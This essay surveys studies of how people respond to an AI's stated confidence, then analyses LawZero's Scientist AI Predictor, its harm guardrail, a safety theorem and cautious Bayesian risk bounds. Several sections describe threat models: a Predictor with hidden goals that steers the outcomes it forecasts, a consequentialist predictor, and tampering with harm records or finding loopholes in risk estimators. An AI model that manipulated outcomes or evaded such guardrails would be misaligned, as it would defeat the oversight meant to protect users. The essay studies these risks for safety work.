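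The warning made people trust both the AI's answers and its stated confidence less, although the answers were as accurate as before. It would have been better to keep using the answers and subtract about ten points from the stated confidence. Ten practice photographs may have been too few for people to learn this, and the warning's only example was an invented AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Users who are told only that a system is overconfident don't know how much to lower its probabilities.

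People's general trust in an AI can also distort how they use it, even when it is calibrated. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people answer 30 questions with advice from a simulated AI. After each question, participants learned the right answer and reported how much they trusted the AI. Laypeople answered science questions with either a calibrated or an overconfident AI, while doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms with a calibrated one. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

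Trust wasn't randomly assigned, so part of this difference may come from differences between the doctors who trusted the AI and those who didn't. But the laypeople showed a similar pattern with both AIs, and low trust was most common with the overconfident one. Feedback therefore made people more cautious with the overconfident AI, but a general loss of trust also leads people to reject good answers. In the same experiments, when people's trust was high, making them wait ten seconds before deciding reduced their acceptance of wrong advice.

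### Trusting one's own judgement too much

Many people give an AI's probability less weight than it deserves. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people predicted share prices from short summaries of companies' calls with investors. When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its prediction 23% of the time if they were confident in their own answer and 42% of the time if they weren't. Telling them the AI was 80% accurate instead of 51% raised the switching rate only from 27% to 36%.

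There is reason to doubt that people's caution would cancel out an AI's overconfidence, even if they discounted every AI in this way. In an online experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people judged whether statements were true or false, often with a calibrated probability from an AI based on GPT-4o. This is very close to how someone would use a truth-estimating system. When the AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had simply followed it.

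The main cause was that people overrated their own impressions, while giving the AI's probabilities about the right weight. With an overconfident system, a person who does this would still treat its exaggerated probabilities as accurate and would add errors of their own. They would sometimes reject a false statement that the system rated at 99%, but only when their own impression suggested it was false.

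People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, although the effect on accuracy was small. With an overconfident system, people would therefore check least carefully where its probabilities are most exaggerated. The best arrangement in the experiment was to let the AI decide alone when it was confident and leave the uncertain statements to people. This depends on the AI being calibrated, because an overconfident one would decide too many cases alone.

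Human judgement may also become a weaker safeguard as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that, if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o in the fact-checking task, the best division of work would still have people handle some statements, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### When people have better clues than confidence

Ignoring an AI's confidence can be sensible. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players formed teams and worked with 16 AI agents in a tournament. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI agents' answers with their confidence and explanations, and then decided what to submit. The AI helped a great deal, raising the teams' accuracy from 43% on their first answers to 82% on their final ones.

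Confidence only weakly predicted whether teams switched answers. From video recordings, the researchers found that teams revising an answer followed agreement among the AI agents in 55% of cases, their own knowledge in 35%, and stated confidence in only 2%. The choices based on confidence were right only about half the time. When the players and the AI disagreed, choosing by confidence was hardly better than guessing.

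Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered "carbon" with 93% confidence and another correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%. A team that always followed the higher number would have lost the points. Two systems can have different calibration errors, so 93% from one may be less reliable than 87% from another.

The players' preferred clue could also mislead them. When one of the two agents agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. But teams learned from experience, and their success in picking the right agent when the two disagreed rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. To choose between them, teams relied mainly on their own knowledge of the subject and rarely on an agent's reputation.

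People may also check the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Each verdict came with a certainty score and two source documents that participants could open, and some participants also saw a written explanation. Participants had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the stated certainty was high or low and whether the verdict was right or wrong.

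Evidence lets people catch a confident error without knowing anything about the system's calibration, but a system that returns only a probability gives them none to check. Even when it is provided, evidence helps only if people read it. The documents in the experiment were one click away on the same page, and Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people opened at least one linked source only 22–28% of the time.

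### Radiologists and calibrated advice

Professional experience doesn't seem to be enough to solve these problems. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from past patients. An AI supplied probabilities for various diseases, and its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they did better when the AI was highly confident but worse when it was uncertain.

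They responded too weakly to the AI's assessment and treated it as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same image. The forecaster made the same mistake by treating newspaper reprints of one agency's report as independent evidence. Counting shared evidence twice can lead a person to an overconfident decision, even if both estimates are reasonable and the AI is perfectly calibrated.

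In the researchers' model, treating the two assessments as independent could make decisions worse than having no AI. Giving the AI too little weight would reduce the benefit of its advice, at most to zero.

The radiology experiment was close to everyday work, because many radiologists read images remotely and the interface resembled the ones they normally use. But it measured the radiologists' agreement with five senior specialists, since most of the chest conditions have no definitive test. Where a test exists, whether a patient gets it often depends on the radiologist's recommendation. Hospital records therefore lack outcomes for many cases where a radiologist might have been wrong, so it is hard to learn from them whether professionals correct an AI's errors.

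There is even less evidence about professionals using an overconfident system. Srinivasan and Thomason wanted to test one with doctors too, but could not recruit enough.

### How an AI's confidence spreads to its users

The people in these experiments used their own judgement to decide when to follow the AI, which becomes harder if the AI changes how confident they are in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and gave their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was nearly calibrated. The participants were right 64% of the time on their own.

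Participants' average self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence while they worked with the AI, and afterwards it stayed closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Feedback after each prediction weakened this effect, and participants who received it showed no significant difference in self-confidence between the first and last stages.

The change worsened most participants' calibration. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its 80% confidence widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Before they encountered the AI, more confident participants tended to be slightly more accurate, but afterwards confidence and accuracy were not significantly related.

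The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice may explain some of the increase in confidence. But practice alone would not as easily explain why people who started out more confident than the AI often became less confident. If the effect is real, an AI's confidence can weaken a safeguard against its own errors. A doctor who is right 64% of the time should usually be readier to defer than one who is right 80% of the time, but may come to feel just as certain.

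### The blood-cell study

If people copy an AI's level of confidence, a less confident AI might make overconfident people more cautious. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, published in November 2026, tested this with 300 novices, who estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each one. For the next 100, they saw an AI's assessment after giving their own. They then took a test without feedback or AI.

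All participants saw output from the underconfident classifier mentioned in the first section, but the researchers displayed it differently to each of three groups of 100. One group saw the original probabilities, another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were much closer to 0% or 100%, and the third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group shown understated probabilities became better calibrated. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.046, and its average slope on the log-odds scale, where 1 means no exaggeration, rose from 0.29 to 0.55. The novices were right about 70% of the time at the start, yet almost half of their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%. The recalibrated AI also gave such extreme probabilities for more than 80% of the cells, which was appropriate for its 94% accuracy but a poor example for people who were right about 70% of the time.

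The novices mostly learned to be less certain about all the cells, rather than learning which ones were hard to judge. The researchers tested this by correcting each person's general tendency to exaggerate, then comparing the corrected estimates from before and after the AI. If people had learned which cells were difficult, these estimates should have become noticeably more informative. They improved only slightly, and no more than in the group that saw no probabilities.

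This result is about teaching, because participants always gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's and took the final test without it. The AI never helped anyone with a decision that counted. The understated probabilities would be less useful to someone who needs the AI's help to decide. Miscalibration added 0.036 to the Brier score of the understated probabilities and 0.005 to that of the recalibrated ones, so anyone who simply adopted the AI's numbers would do 0.031 worse with the understated version. A doctor who needs 90% certainty to start treatment could wait too long if the AI gave a probability of 80% when the true frequency was 95%.

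The paper cites evidence that people make more accurate decisions with an AI's help when its probabilities are exaggerated, because they trust it more. Exaggeration might work if people give the AI too little weight and all mistakes are equally harmful. It becomes dangerous when a user or program treats the exaggerated probability as accurate and a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a success does good. The paper rejects secretly misreporting an AI's uncertainty and proposes keeping the calibrated probability available alongside any version adjusted for teaching.

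### Late outcomes and changing systems

In everyday use, the feedback that helped Li and Steyvers' participants may arrive months later or not at all. Someone who asks whether a treatment will prevent a disease in ten years has to wait to find out if the system was right. Until then, they may judge the system by whether it agrees with them, as participants in the photo experiment had to do. That could increase their trust in a system that shares their mistakes.

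People who get prompt feedback on an AI's answers can still stop relying on it too late or too early. In another part of the trivia tournament, the AI agents could answer without consulting their human teammates, but a team could mute an agent for the rest of the game. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was "Christ", and its team immediately asked to mute it. Gor and colleagues estimated that 73% of muting decisions came too late. Another 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average. Muting still raised the scores of eight of the nine teams.

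An update can make a user's correction for miscalibration wrong. Suppose a user has learned to treat the example system's 99% as 91%, and acts only when the corrected probability is above 95%. The developer then recalibrates the system, so that statements it rates at 99% are true 99% of the time. Until the user learns about the change, they will refuse to act on statements that are reliable enough.

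A change in the other direction is more dangerous. If a calibrated system becomes overconfident after an update, a user who has learned to trust it will act on statements rated at 99% that are now true only 91% of the time. At a threshold of 95%, a mistake loses 19 units for every unit a success gains, so the user loses about 0.8 units per statement on average. Even with immediate feedback, there is a 38% chance that the first ten such statements will all be true, giving the user no sign that anything has changed. If the user is a program with a fixed threshold, it will keep acting on these statements until someone changes the threshold or corrects the probabilities.

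## What the safety argument for an honest predictor covers

LawZero's guardrail would be a program of this kind, acting on the Predictor's probabilities without a person checking each one. The safety argument for it mostly concerns the possibility that training could produce a Predictor with goals of its own, which understates risks to bring about some outcome. Bengio and colleagues use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. But a Predictor without any goals can also understate a risk because it is overconfident, and the argument offers much less protection against that.

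### Separating facts from claims

People write to persuade and deceive as well as to inform, so a model that learns to continue their text can learn to persuade and deceive too. It can also repeat popular falsehoods.

LawZero's solution is to sort every training record into one of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Almost everything else is a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. One example is a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The claim is false, but the record is accurate because the society did make it.

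The truth of the claim then becomes a latent variable, something the Predictor can't observe and has to infer. A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent variables that might account for a record. Whenever someone asserts a claim, the Explainer must include "the claim is true" among these variables, and the Predictor gives it a probability.

This could help with the forecaster's mistake of counting one news agency's report three times. The minister's resignation would explain all three stories, but so would a false agency report that two newspapers copied. The sources and dates in the records give the Predictor a way to recognise the copying, but it may still give the copying too little weight and arrive at 99% instead of 91%.

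The Predictor also has to learn what "is true" means in fields where the data contain few direct observations, such as politics. Bengio and colleagues expect it to manage this because one fact can explain many different people's reports, but they treat this as an assumption that developers need to test.

### Training towards the posterior

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

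where y is the statement, x is the context of the question, D_n is the fixed dataset of n records and P_0 is the starting belief, or prior. The prior covers a vast range of theories about how the world works and favours those with short descriptions. The training objective J has to be zero if the Predictor matches the posterior on every question, and positive otherwise. The paper states this as a requirement and doesn't give a formula for J.

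Unlike a proper scoring rule, this objective can also apply to claims that nobody can check, because it can penalise inconsistent probabilities. Suppose the Predictor gives a new drug a 50% chance of working before any trial. It also estimates that a trial would succeed 80% of the time if the drug works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After one successful trial, these numbers imply an 80% chance that the drug works. If the Predictor assigns 95% instead, its probabilities are inconsistent, and training can correct them even if nobody ever learns whether the drug works. Consistency can't show whether the 80% and 20% were right, so those estimates have to be checked against observed data.

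### No reward for consequences

A developer who rewarded a Predictor for the accuracy of its published forecasts could encourage it to bring about the outcomes it predicts. LawZero illustrates this danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the team's results accurately. The player can predict a defeat and then lose on purpose.

LawZero therefore wants training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of it depends on what happens when people use the Predictor's answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of an answer, but developers must not reward it for those effects or choose between two versions by comparing how accurate their forecasts were after release. If developers find that the Predictor is overconfident in use, they can add the outcomes to the dataset for a later training run, but they must not let those outcomes influence the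 current one.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version based on symmetry. Suppose a number moves one step left or right at a time, and a published forecast of "right" makes a step to the right more likely, within limits of 25% and 75%. Any forecast within those limits comes true on average. A Predictor could therefore steer the number towards +5 by forecasting "right" whenever the number was lower and "left" whenever it was higher. Its mirror image would steer towards −5. If a Predictor has to behave the same way after someone swaps left and right, it can't steer towards either. But it could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry doesn't exclude every goal.

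A related problem arises when more than one forecast would come true, as 5% and 95% both would in the earlier bank example. In LawZero's design, the Predictor leaves the choice between such forecasts to the software around it, called the Scaffold. The Scaffold follows an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold obtains two more probabilities from the Predictor. One is the probability of a harmful event H, which the designers have specified, if the answer goes out. The other is the probability of H if the user receives "no prediction" instead. The guardrail then calculates

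increase = log-odds of H with the answer − log-odds of H without it

and withholds the answer if the increase is at least a threshold α.

In LawZero's example, a user wants to know whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing that first estimate would lead to harm. If the probability of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.7, and the Scaffold would withhold the answer if its threshold were 3.7 or lower.

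The same Predictor answers the question and estimates the harm, so a calibration fault can affect both. The harm estimates are also especially hard to check because only one of the two cases ever happens, just as nobody can observe whether a treated patient would have had a heart attack without treatment. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes accurately evaluating such counterfactual questions as an open problem.

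The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. This is reasonable for the toxin, but a doctor who needs a probability to treat an emergency patient may do harm by waiting. Bengio and colleagues note that such uses need a separate analysis.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H, over the whole period of use, by more than a limit A_safe compared with never answering. These log-odds are calculated from the posterior P_n.

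Training involves chance, for example in the network's starting weights and the order of the data, so it could produce many different Predictors. The theorem groups them into narrow loss bands, each containing Predictors with almost the same value of J. At every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. After training, the share in each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is an average of these shares over all bands, so it can't be higher than that either. For example, if at most one in a million Predictors in any band is dangerous at the start, and training makes them at most 1,000 times as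 common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most 1 in 1,000.

The inequality requires that C_bad is finite and that training never reaches a Predictor that was impossible at the start. To conclude from it that a deployed system is safe, we need several further assumptions:

- Dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band, so R_shell is small.
- Training doesn't favour them much, so C_bad × R_shell stays small.
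- Nobody has designed the prior or selected the data to steer people towards harm.
- The guardrail would keep the total risk below A_safe if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly.
- The designers have specified the right harmful event.

The fourth assumption is necessary because the guardrail checks each answer separately. Suppose the odds of a disaster are one in a million and each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds by 0.01. Every answer would pass a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1, but if the increases add up, the odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability of disaster reaches 2.2%.

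### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues argue that a serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly clear 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues present this only as an illustration and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Overconfidence can make errors depend on each other. If 1% of the Predictors in a band understate every small risk, that one fault could produce all 10,000 errors, and about 1% of the band would be dangerous. These Predictors would count as dangerous even if they had no goals, because the definition depends only on the harm. A fault this broad raises the loss on many questions, so training should make it less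 common, but R_shell takes its value from the worst band. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors coincide with errors that are common among Predictors with the same loss.

The argument that C_bad is small relies on the Predictor not being rewarded for the consequences of its outputs. In *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant summarises the opposing view that the model that best predicts the data may be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. On this view, consequentialists may predict best because they are more general than collections of rules of thumb. If so, training for accuracy alone could favour goal-directed Predictors, and C_bad could be large.

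Bengio and colleagues reply that a goal-directed Predictor would still have to misstate risks in a coordinated way to be dangerous, and that each misstatement would raise its loss. How well this penalty prevents harm depends on how many misstatements the harm requires. A few well-chosen ones might barely raise the loss.

LawZero describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small", but nobody has estimated either term, and the paper acknowledges that neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if they found none.

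### Honest mistakes and the real world

The safety argument in *AI Safety* (2026) explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. If the Predictor gives a diagnosis a probability of 99% when it should be 91%, and a doctor therefore prescribes a dangerous treatment, the theorem doesn't cover the harm to the patient. The argument also excludes deliberate misuse, hostile queries, agents built around the Predictor and interactions between several Predictors. The paper therefore treats the Predictor as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

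A second gap comes from using the posterior to measure safety. Suppose the data contain no sign that two drugs interact, so the posterior gives their combination a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, but the actual rate is 3%. A Predictor that outputs 0.1% has no error by the theorem's standard. More computing power would not change its estimate, because the missing information isn't in the data.

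More data usually helps, but only if the true explanation is among the theories the prior allows. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when it isn't, using an example that works like a coin toss. Suppose a coin is fair, but the prior allows only two equally likely theories, that it lands heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the first theory by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds in favor of the first theory are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The posterior therefore gives the next toss a 90% chance of heads, although the true chance is 50%.

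A result at least this uneven, in either direction, happens in about 37% of runs of 100 tosses. However many tosses follow, the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. The forecaster is honest and calculates exactly, but it is badly miscalibrated.

The 2026 paper avoids this problem by requiring the prior to include at least one correct model. Its authors consider this reasonable because the prior includes anything people can express in language, mathematics or computer code. But a correct model with a very long description would start with a tiny probability, and might need far more data than anyone has to overtake a simpler, wrong one.

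### Can computing power, margins and abstention close the gap?

Bengio and colleagues address honest overconfidence in a separate argument about accuracy. They call a Predictor epistemically cautious if it is almost never much more confident than the posterior. For a small number ρ, they count a failure when the Predictor gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 and the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or when it gives a probability below ρ/2 and the posterior is above ρ. With ρ = 2%, a failure means giving more than 99% when the posterior is below 98%, or less than 1% when it is above 2%. The share of questions with such failures goes to zero as training continues.

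Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough training, the Predictor comes arbitrarily close to the posterior on almost all the questions users ask. This assumption already contains most of the proof's result. A failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between the Predictor and the posterior, so failures must become rare too. The assumption doesn't include a rate of convergence, so we can't use it to work out how much computing power would make the Predictor 99.9% reliable.

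"Almost all" also allows the rare, severe errors discussed earlier. If failures fell to one question in 100,000, a guardrail that checked a million commands a day would still have about ten failures daily. The paper accepts that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare questions and recommends extra caution in safety-critical uses.

That caution means using margins and abstaining. If the Predictor's probability is within δ of the posterior, a guardrail meant to keep the posterior risk below 1% can release only answers with a stated risk below 1% − δ. With an error of 0.3 percentage points, the cut-off is 0.7%. The system with doubled log-odds is off by 3 percentage points when its stated risk is 0.1%. If its true frequencies matched the posterior, a margin large enough to cover that error would put the cut-off below zero, and the guardrail could not release any answers.

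To choose the margin, developers also need to know δ, but they can't compare the Predictor with the posterior directly because they can't compute the posterior. The paper leaves an estimator for the guardrail's error to future work. Abstaining when the Predictor is uncertain has the same weakness, because an overconfident Predictor doesn't appear uncertain in the cases where abstention would help most.

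The reply therefore gives a reason to expect improvement as computing power grows, but it doesn't establish that any particular Predictor is safe to act on. Margins that cover only the distance to the posterior also don't protect against errors in the posterior itself, as in the examples of the two drugs and the coin.

### The guardrail with an overconfident Predictor

Suppose the Predictor has the same fault as the example system, so we have to halve its log-odds to get the true frequency. It puts the probability of harm at 0.01% if the Scaffold withholds an answer and 0.1% if the Scaffold releases one.

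| | Harm without the answer | Harm with the answer | Increase in percentage points | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| True | 1.0% | 3.1% | 2.08 | 1.15 |

The Predictor overstates the increase in log-odds by a factor of two but understates the increase in percentage points by a factor of about 23.

The same miscalibration can make a guardrail too strict or too lenient, depending on its rule. With LawZero's criterion and a threshold of 2, the guardrail withholds the answer, which it would release if the Predictor were calibrated. If the guardrail instead allowed any answer estimated to add less than 1 percentage point of risk, it would release this one, which really adds about 2 points.

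LawZero's criterion is also robust to a general tendency to underestimate harm. If the Predictor understated all odds of harm by a factor of 30, the true probabilities would be 0.3% and 2.9%. The difference in log-odds would still be 2.30, because the error cancels when the guardrail subtracts one log-odds value from the other. But the Predictor would understate the increase in percentage points by a factor of 29.

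Other faults do make the guardrail less safe. An underconfident Predictor understates differences in log-odds, so the guardrail releases answers it should block. If the Predictor doesn't recognise that an answer is dangerous, it gives the same probability of harm with and without the answer. The stated increase is then zero on either scale, so neither criterion can detect the danger.

Companies and regulators also don't usually want to limit log-odds. An increase in probability from one in a billion to one in 100 million adds 2.30 to the log-odds, as does an increase from 0.01% to 0.1%. A threshold of 2 would block both, even if the first were negligible. But it would let a calibrated Predictor release the answer in the table, and every 100 releases of such an answer cause about two extra harms. If the limit is 1% per answer, the system fails the second safety test, which limits the probability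 of a severe loss.

A designer with such a limit therefore needs a cap on the probability of harm as well as a log-odds threshold. The cap has to apply to corrected probabilities, because a 1% cap on stated probabilities would allow the stated 0.1% even though the true probability is 3.1%. The log-odds threshold is still useful as a second check, since it can flag an answer that multiplies a risk even if the Predictor underestimates the risk.

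To avoid infinite log-odds, the paper replaces probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with a fixed minimum or maximum. If the minimum were 0.1%, the stated 0.01% would become 0.1%, and the calculated increase would be zero. For rare disasters, designers need to set the minimum well below the smallest risk they care about.

### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

The posterior averages over theories, so it can give a low probability of harm even if one plausible theory predicts a disaster. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio proposed rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts that it will cause major harm. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the risk can't be higher than the most pessimistic of them predicts.

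Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper turns this idea into mathematical bounds. Suppose the data leave three theories about a planned action.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 0.5% |
| C | 5% | 20% |

The average probability of harm is 1.2%. The paper's first bound uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, here C, which gives an upper bound of 20% on the risk. If the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, this method will eventually stop underestimating the true risk, but the proof doesn't establish how many observations that takes.

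The second bound doesn't need independent observations. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any kept theory. With α = 0.04, it keeps all three theories, because C has 5% of the total, and the bound is 20%. With α = 0.1, it drops C and the bound falls to 0.5%, which is less cautious than the simple average of 1.2%.

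The guarantee applies only when α is small enough. If

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is never below the true risk, for any action at any time. To get 95% confidence with 1,024 theories that start out equally probable, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A prior over every theory that people can express would require a much smaller value. If each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, a true theory of 100 bits starts at about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and α has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². The rule could then keep a great many far-fetched theories, some of which predict harm from harmless actions. The paper lists the problem of limiting this overcaution first among its open questions.

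A small α can also protect against tampering with the evidence. H may mean "harm happened" in one theory and "the system recorded harm" in another. As long as the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish the two theories, so the rule can keep both. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail could block the first attempt.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

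Bengio and colleagues tested these bounds in a simulation of a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown rewards. The agent had 10 actions to choose from and up to 25 steps per episode. Ten yes-or-no features described each action, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to an action's average reward. The agent started with equal belief in all 1,024 possible lists and updated its beliefs after each reward.

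If a reward exceeded a certain level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Actions with high average rewards were therefore also the most dangerous. Before each step, a guardrail blocked every action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion was above a limit. If it blocked all ten actions, the episode ended without an explosion.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared guardrails based on the two bounds with one that used the posterior average and another that used the true probabilities.

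| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true probabilities | Almost none at strict limits, many at a limit of 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None at strict limits, many at looser ones | Generally lower than with the true probabilities |
| Second bound, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocked almost everything |
| Second bound, α near 1 | Many | Higher up to a point, then lower as early explosions cut episodes short |
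| First bound | Few | Low, although its assumptions didn't hold |

For intermediate values of α, the second bound performed much like the posterior average, and sometimes had more explosions and less reward. A loose limit was unsafe even with perfect knowledge, because if each of the 25 actions has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The researchers also checked how often the second bound held, meaning it was at least as high as the true risk, with an agent that chose actions at random and no guardrail or explosions to end the episode. For larger values of α, the bound held considerably more often than the theory guaranteed. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, it was usually too low at large α. The high overall rate came from safer actions, for which an overestimate matters less. An evaluator who counted only how often the bound held overall would have missed the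 failures on dangerous actions.

### When the posterior is only approximate

With 1,024 possible lists, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. LawZero's Predictor would have to use a neural network to approximate a posterior over far more theories. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as another open problem, and they also ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator.

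Even a simple error can invalidate the cautious bound. Suppose theories A, B and C have equal prior probabilities, and the network counts every piece of evidence twice. This squares their relative weights, so the posterior probabilities change from 70%, 25% and 5% to about 88%, 11% and 0.5%. With α = 0.04, the rule now drops C, and its bound on the risk falls from 20% to 0.5%. The average also falls, from 1.2% to 0.23%. With a much smaller α, the rule would have kept C, but also more theories that are wrong.

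Bengio distinguishes three kinds of approximation error. The network may assign slightly wrong probabilities to the right theories, which developers could estimate and allow for. It may include theories that the data don't support, which mostly makes it too cautious. It may also miss a plausible theory altogether, which is the serious danger because the network could then be confidently wrong about harm. Developers can't find the missing theory by sampling from the network, since the network almost never produces it.

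Bengio suggests searching beyond the network's own beliefs and making sure it considers every theory in the scientific literature. If this worked, the network would miss only theories that humans had missed too. It would still need to weigh the known theories correctly. In the example with A, B and C, the network considered the theory that predicted harm but gave it too little weight.

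## Decision rules for probabilities known to be imperfect

A user who knows something about the size or pattern of the errors in a system's probabilities can allow for them when deciding, rather than taking the probabilities at face value or ignoring them. The less the user knows about the errors, the more opportunities they must pass up.

### An error band around the stated probability

Suppose the system gives a statement a probability p, and the user knows only that the true frequency q is within e of it. With the gain G, the loss L and the action threshold t = L/(L + G) defined as before, the expected payoff of acting is

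qG − (1 − q)L = (G + L)(q − t)

and not acting pays nothing. If the whole band from p − e to p + e lies on one side of t, the error can't change the decision. If t lies inside the band, the user needs a rule for choosing without knowing q. They could assign probabilities to the values in the band and maximise the average payoff, but as Manski (2021) notes in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, this is appealing only if they have a credible basis for those probabilities. Two other rules do without them.

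The maximin rule picks the action with the best worst-case payoff. The worst case for acting is q = p − e, so the user acts only if p is above t + e. Someone who gains 1 unit if the claim is true and loses 4 if it is false has a threshold of 80%. With an error of up to 5 points, they would act only if the stated probability were above 85%.

The minimax-regret rule compares each action with what the user would have done if they had known q. The largest regret from acting is (G + L)(t − p + e), at the bottom of the band, and the largest regret from not acting is (G + L)(p + e − t), at the top. The first amount is smaller whenever p is above t, so the threshold stays at 80%. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives the general form of the rule, which is to act if the midpoint of the band is above the threshold.

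Manski prefers regret because it measures how much the user loses by not knowing the truth. Maximin also has the drawback of favouring whichever option has a certain payoff. In Manski's main medical example, that option is surgery, which leaves the patient equally well off whether or not the tumour was malignant, while the outcome of waiting depends on the tumour. If the threshold for surgery is a 20% risk and the stated risk can be wrong by up to 5 points, a maximin surgeon operates once the stated risk reaches 15%, although the same rule raised the threshold in the previous example. A surgeon who minimises regret keeps the threshold at 20%.

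### When even 100% is too low

Now suppose a correct action gains 1 unit and a mistake loses 99, so the threshold for acting is 99%, and the error is still up to 5 points. If the system gives a probability of 100%, the band of possible frequencies runs from 95% to 100%, since a frequency can't exceed 100%.

- In the worst case, acting pays 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99 = −4 units. Not acting pays 0, so the maximin rule is not to act.
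- Acting could therefore cause a regret of 4 units. Not acting could cause a regret of at most 1 unit, the gain missed if the statement is certainly true. The minimax-regret rule is also not to act.

A lower stated probability makes acting look worse, so this system can never justify the action under either rule. At a 99% threshold, maximin can justify acting only if the error is below 1 percentage point, and minimax regret only if it is below 2.

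| Action threshold | Largest error | Maximin: act above | Minimax regret: act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 points | 85% | 80% |
| 96% | 5 points | never | 97% |
| 99% | 5 points | never | never |
| 99% | 1.5 points | never | 99.5% |
| 99% | 0.5 points | 99.5% | 99% |

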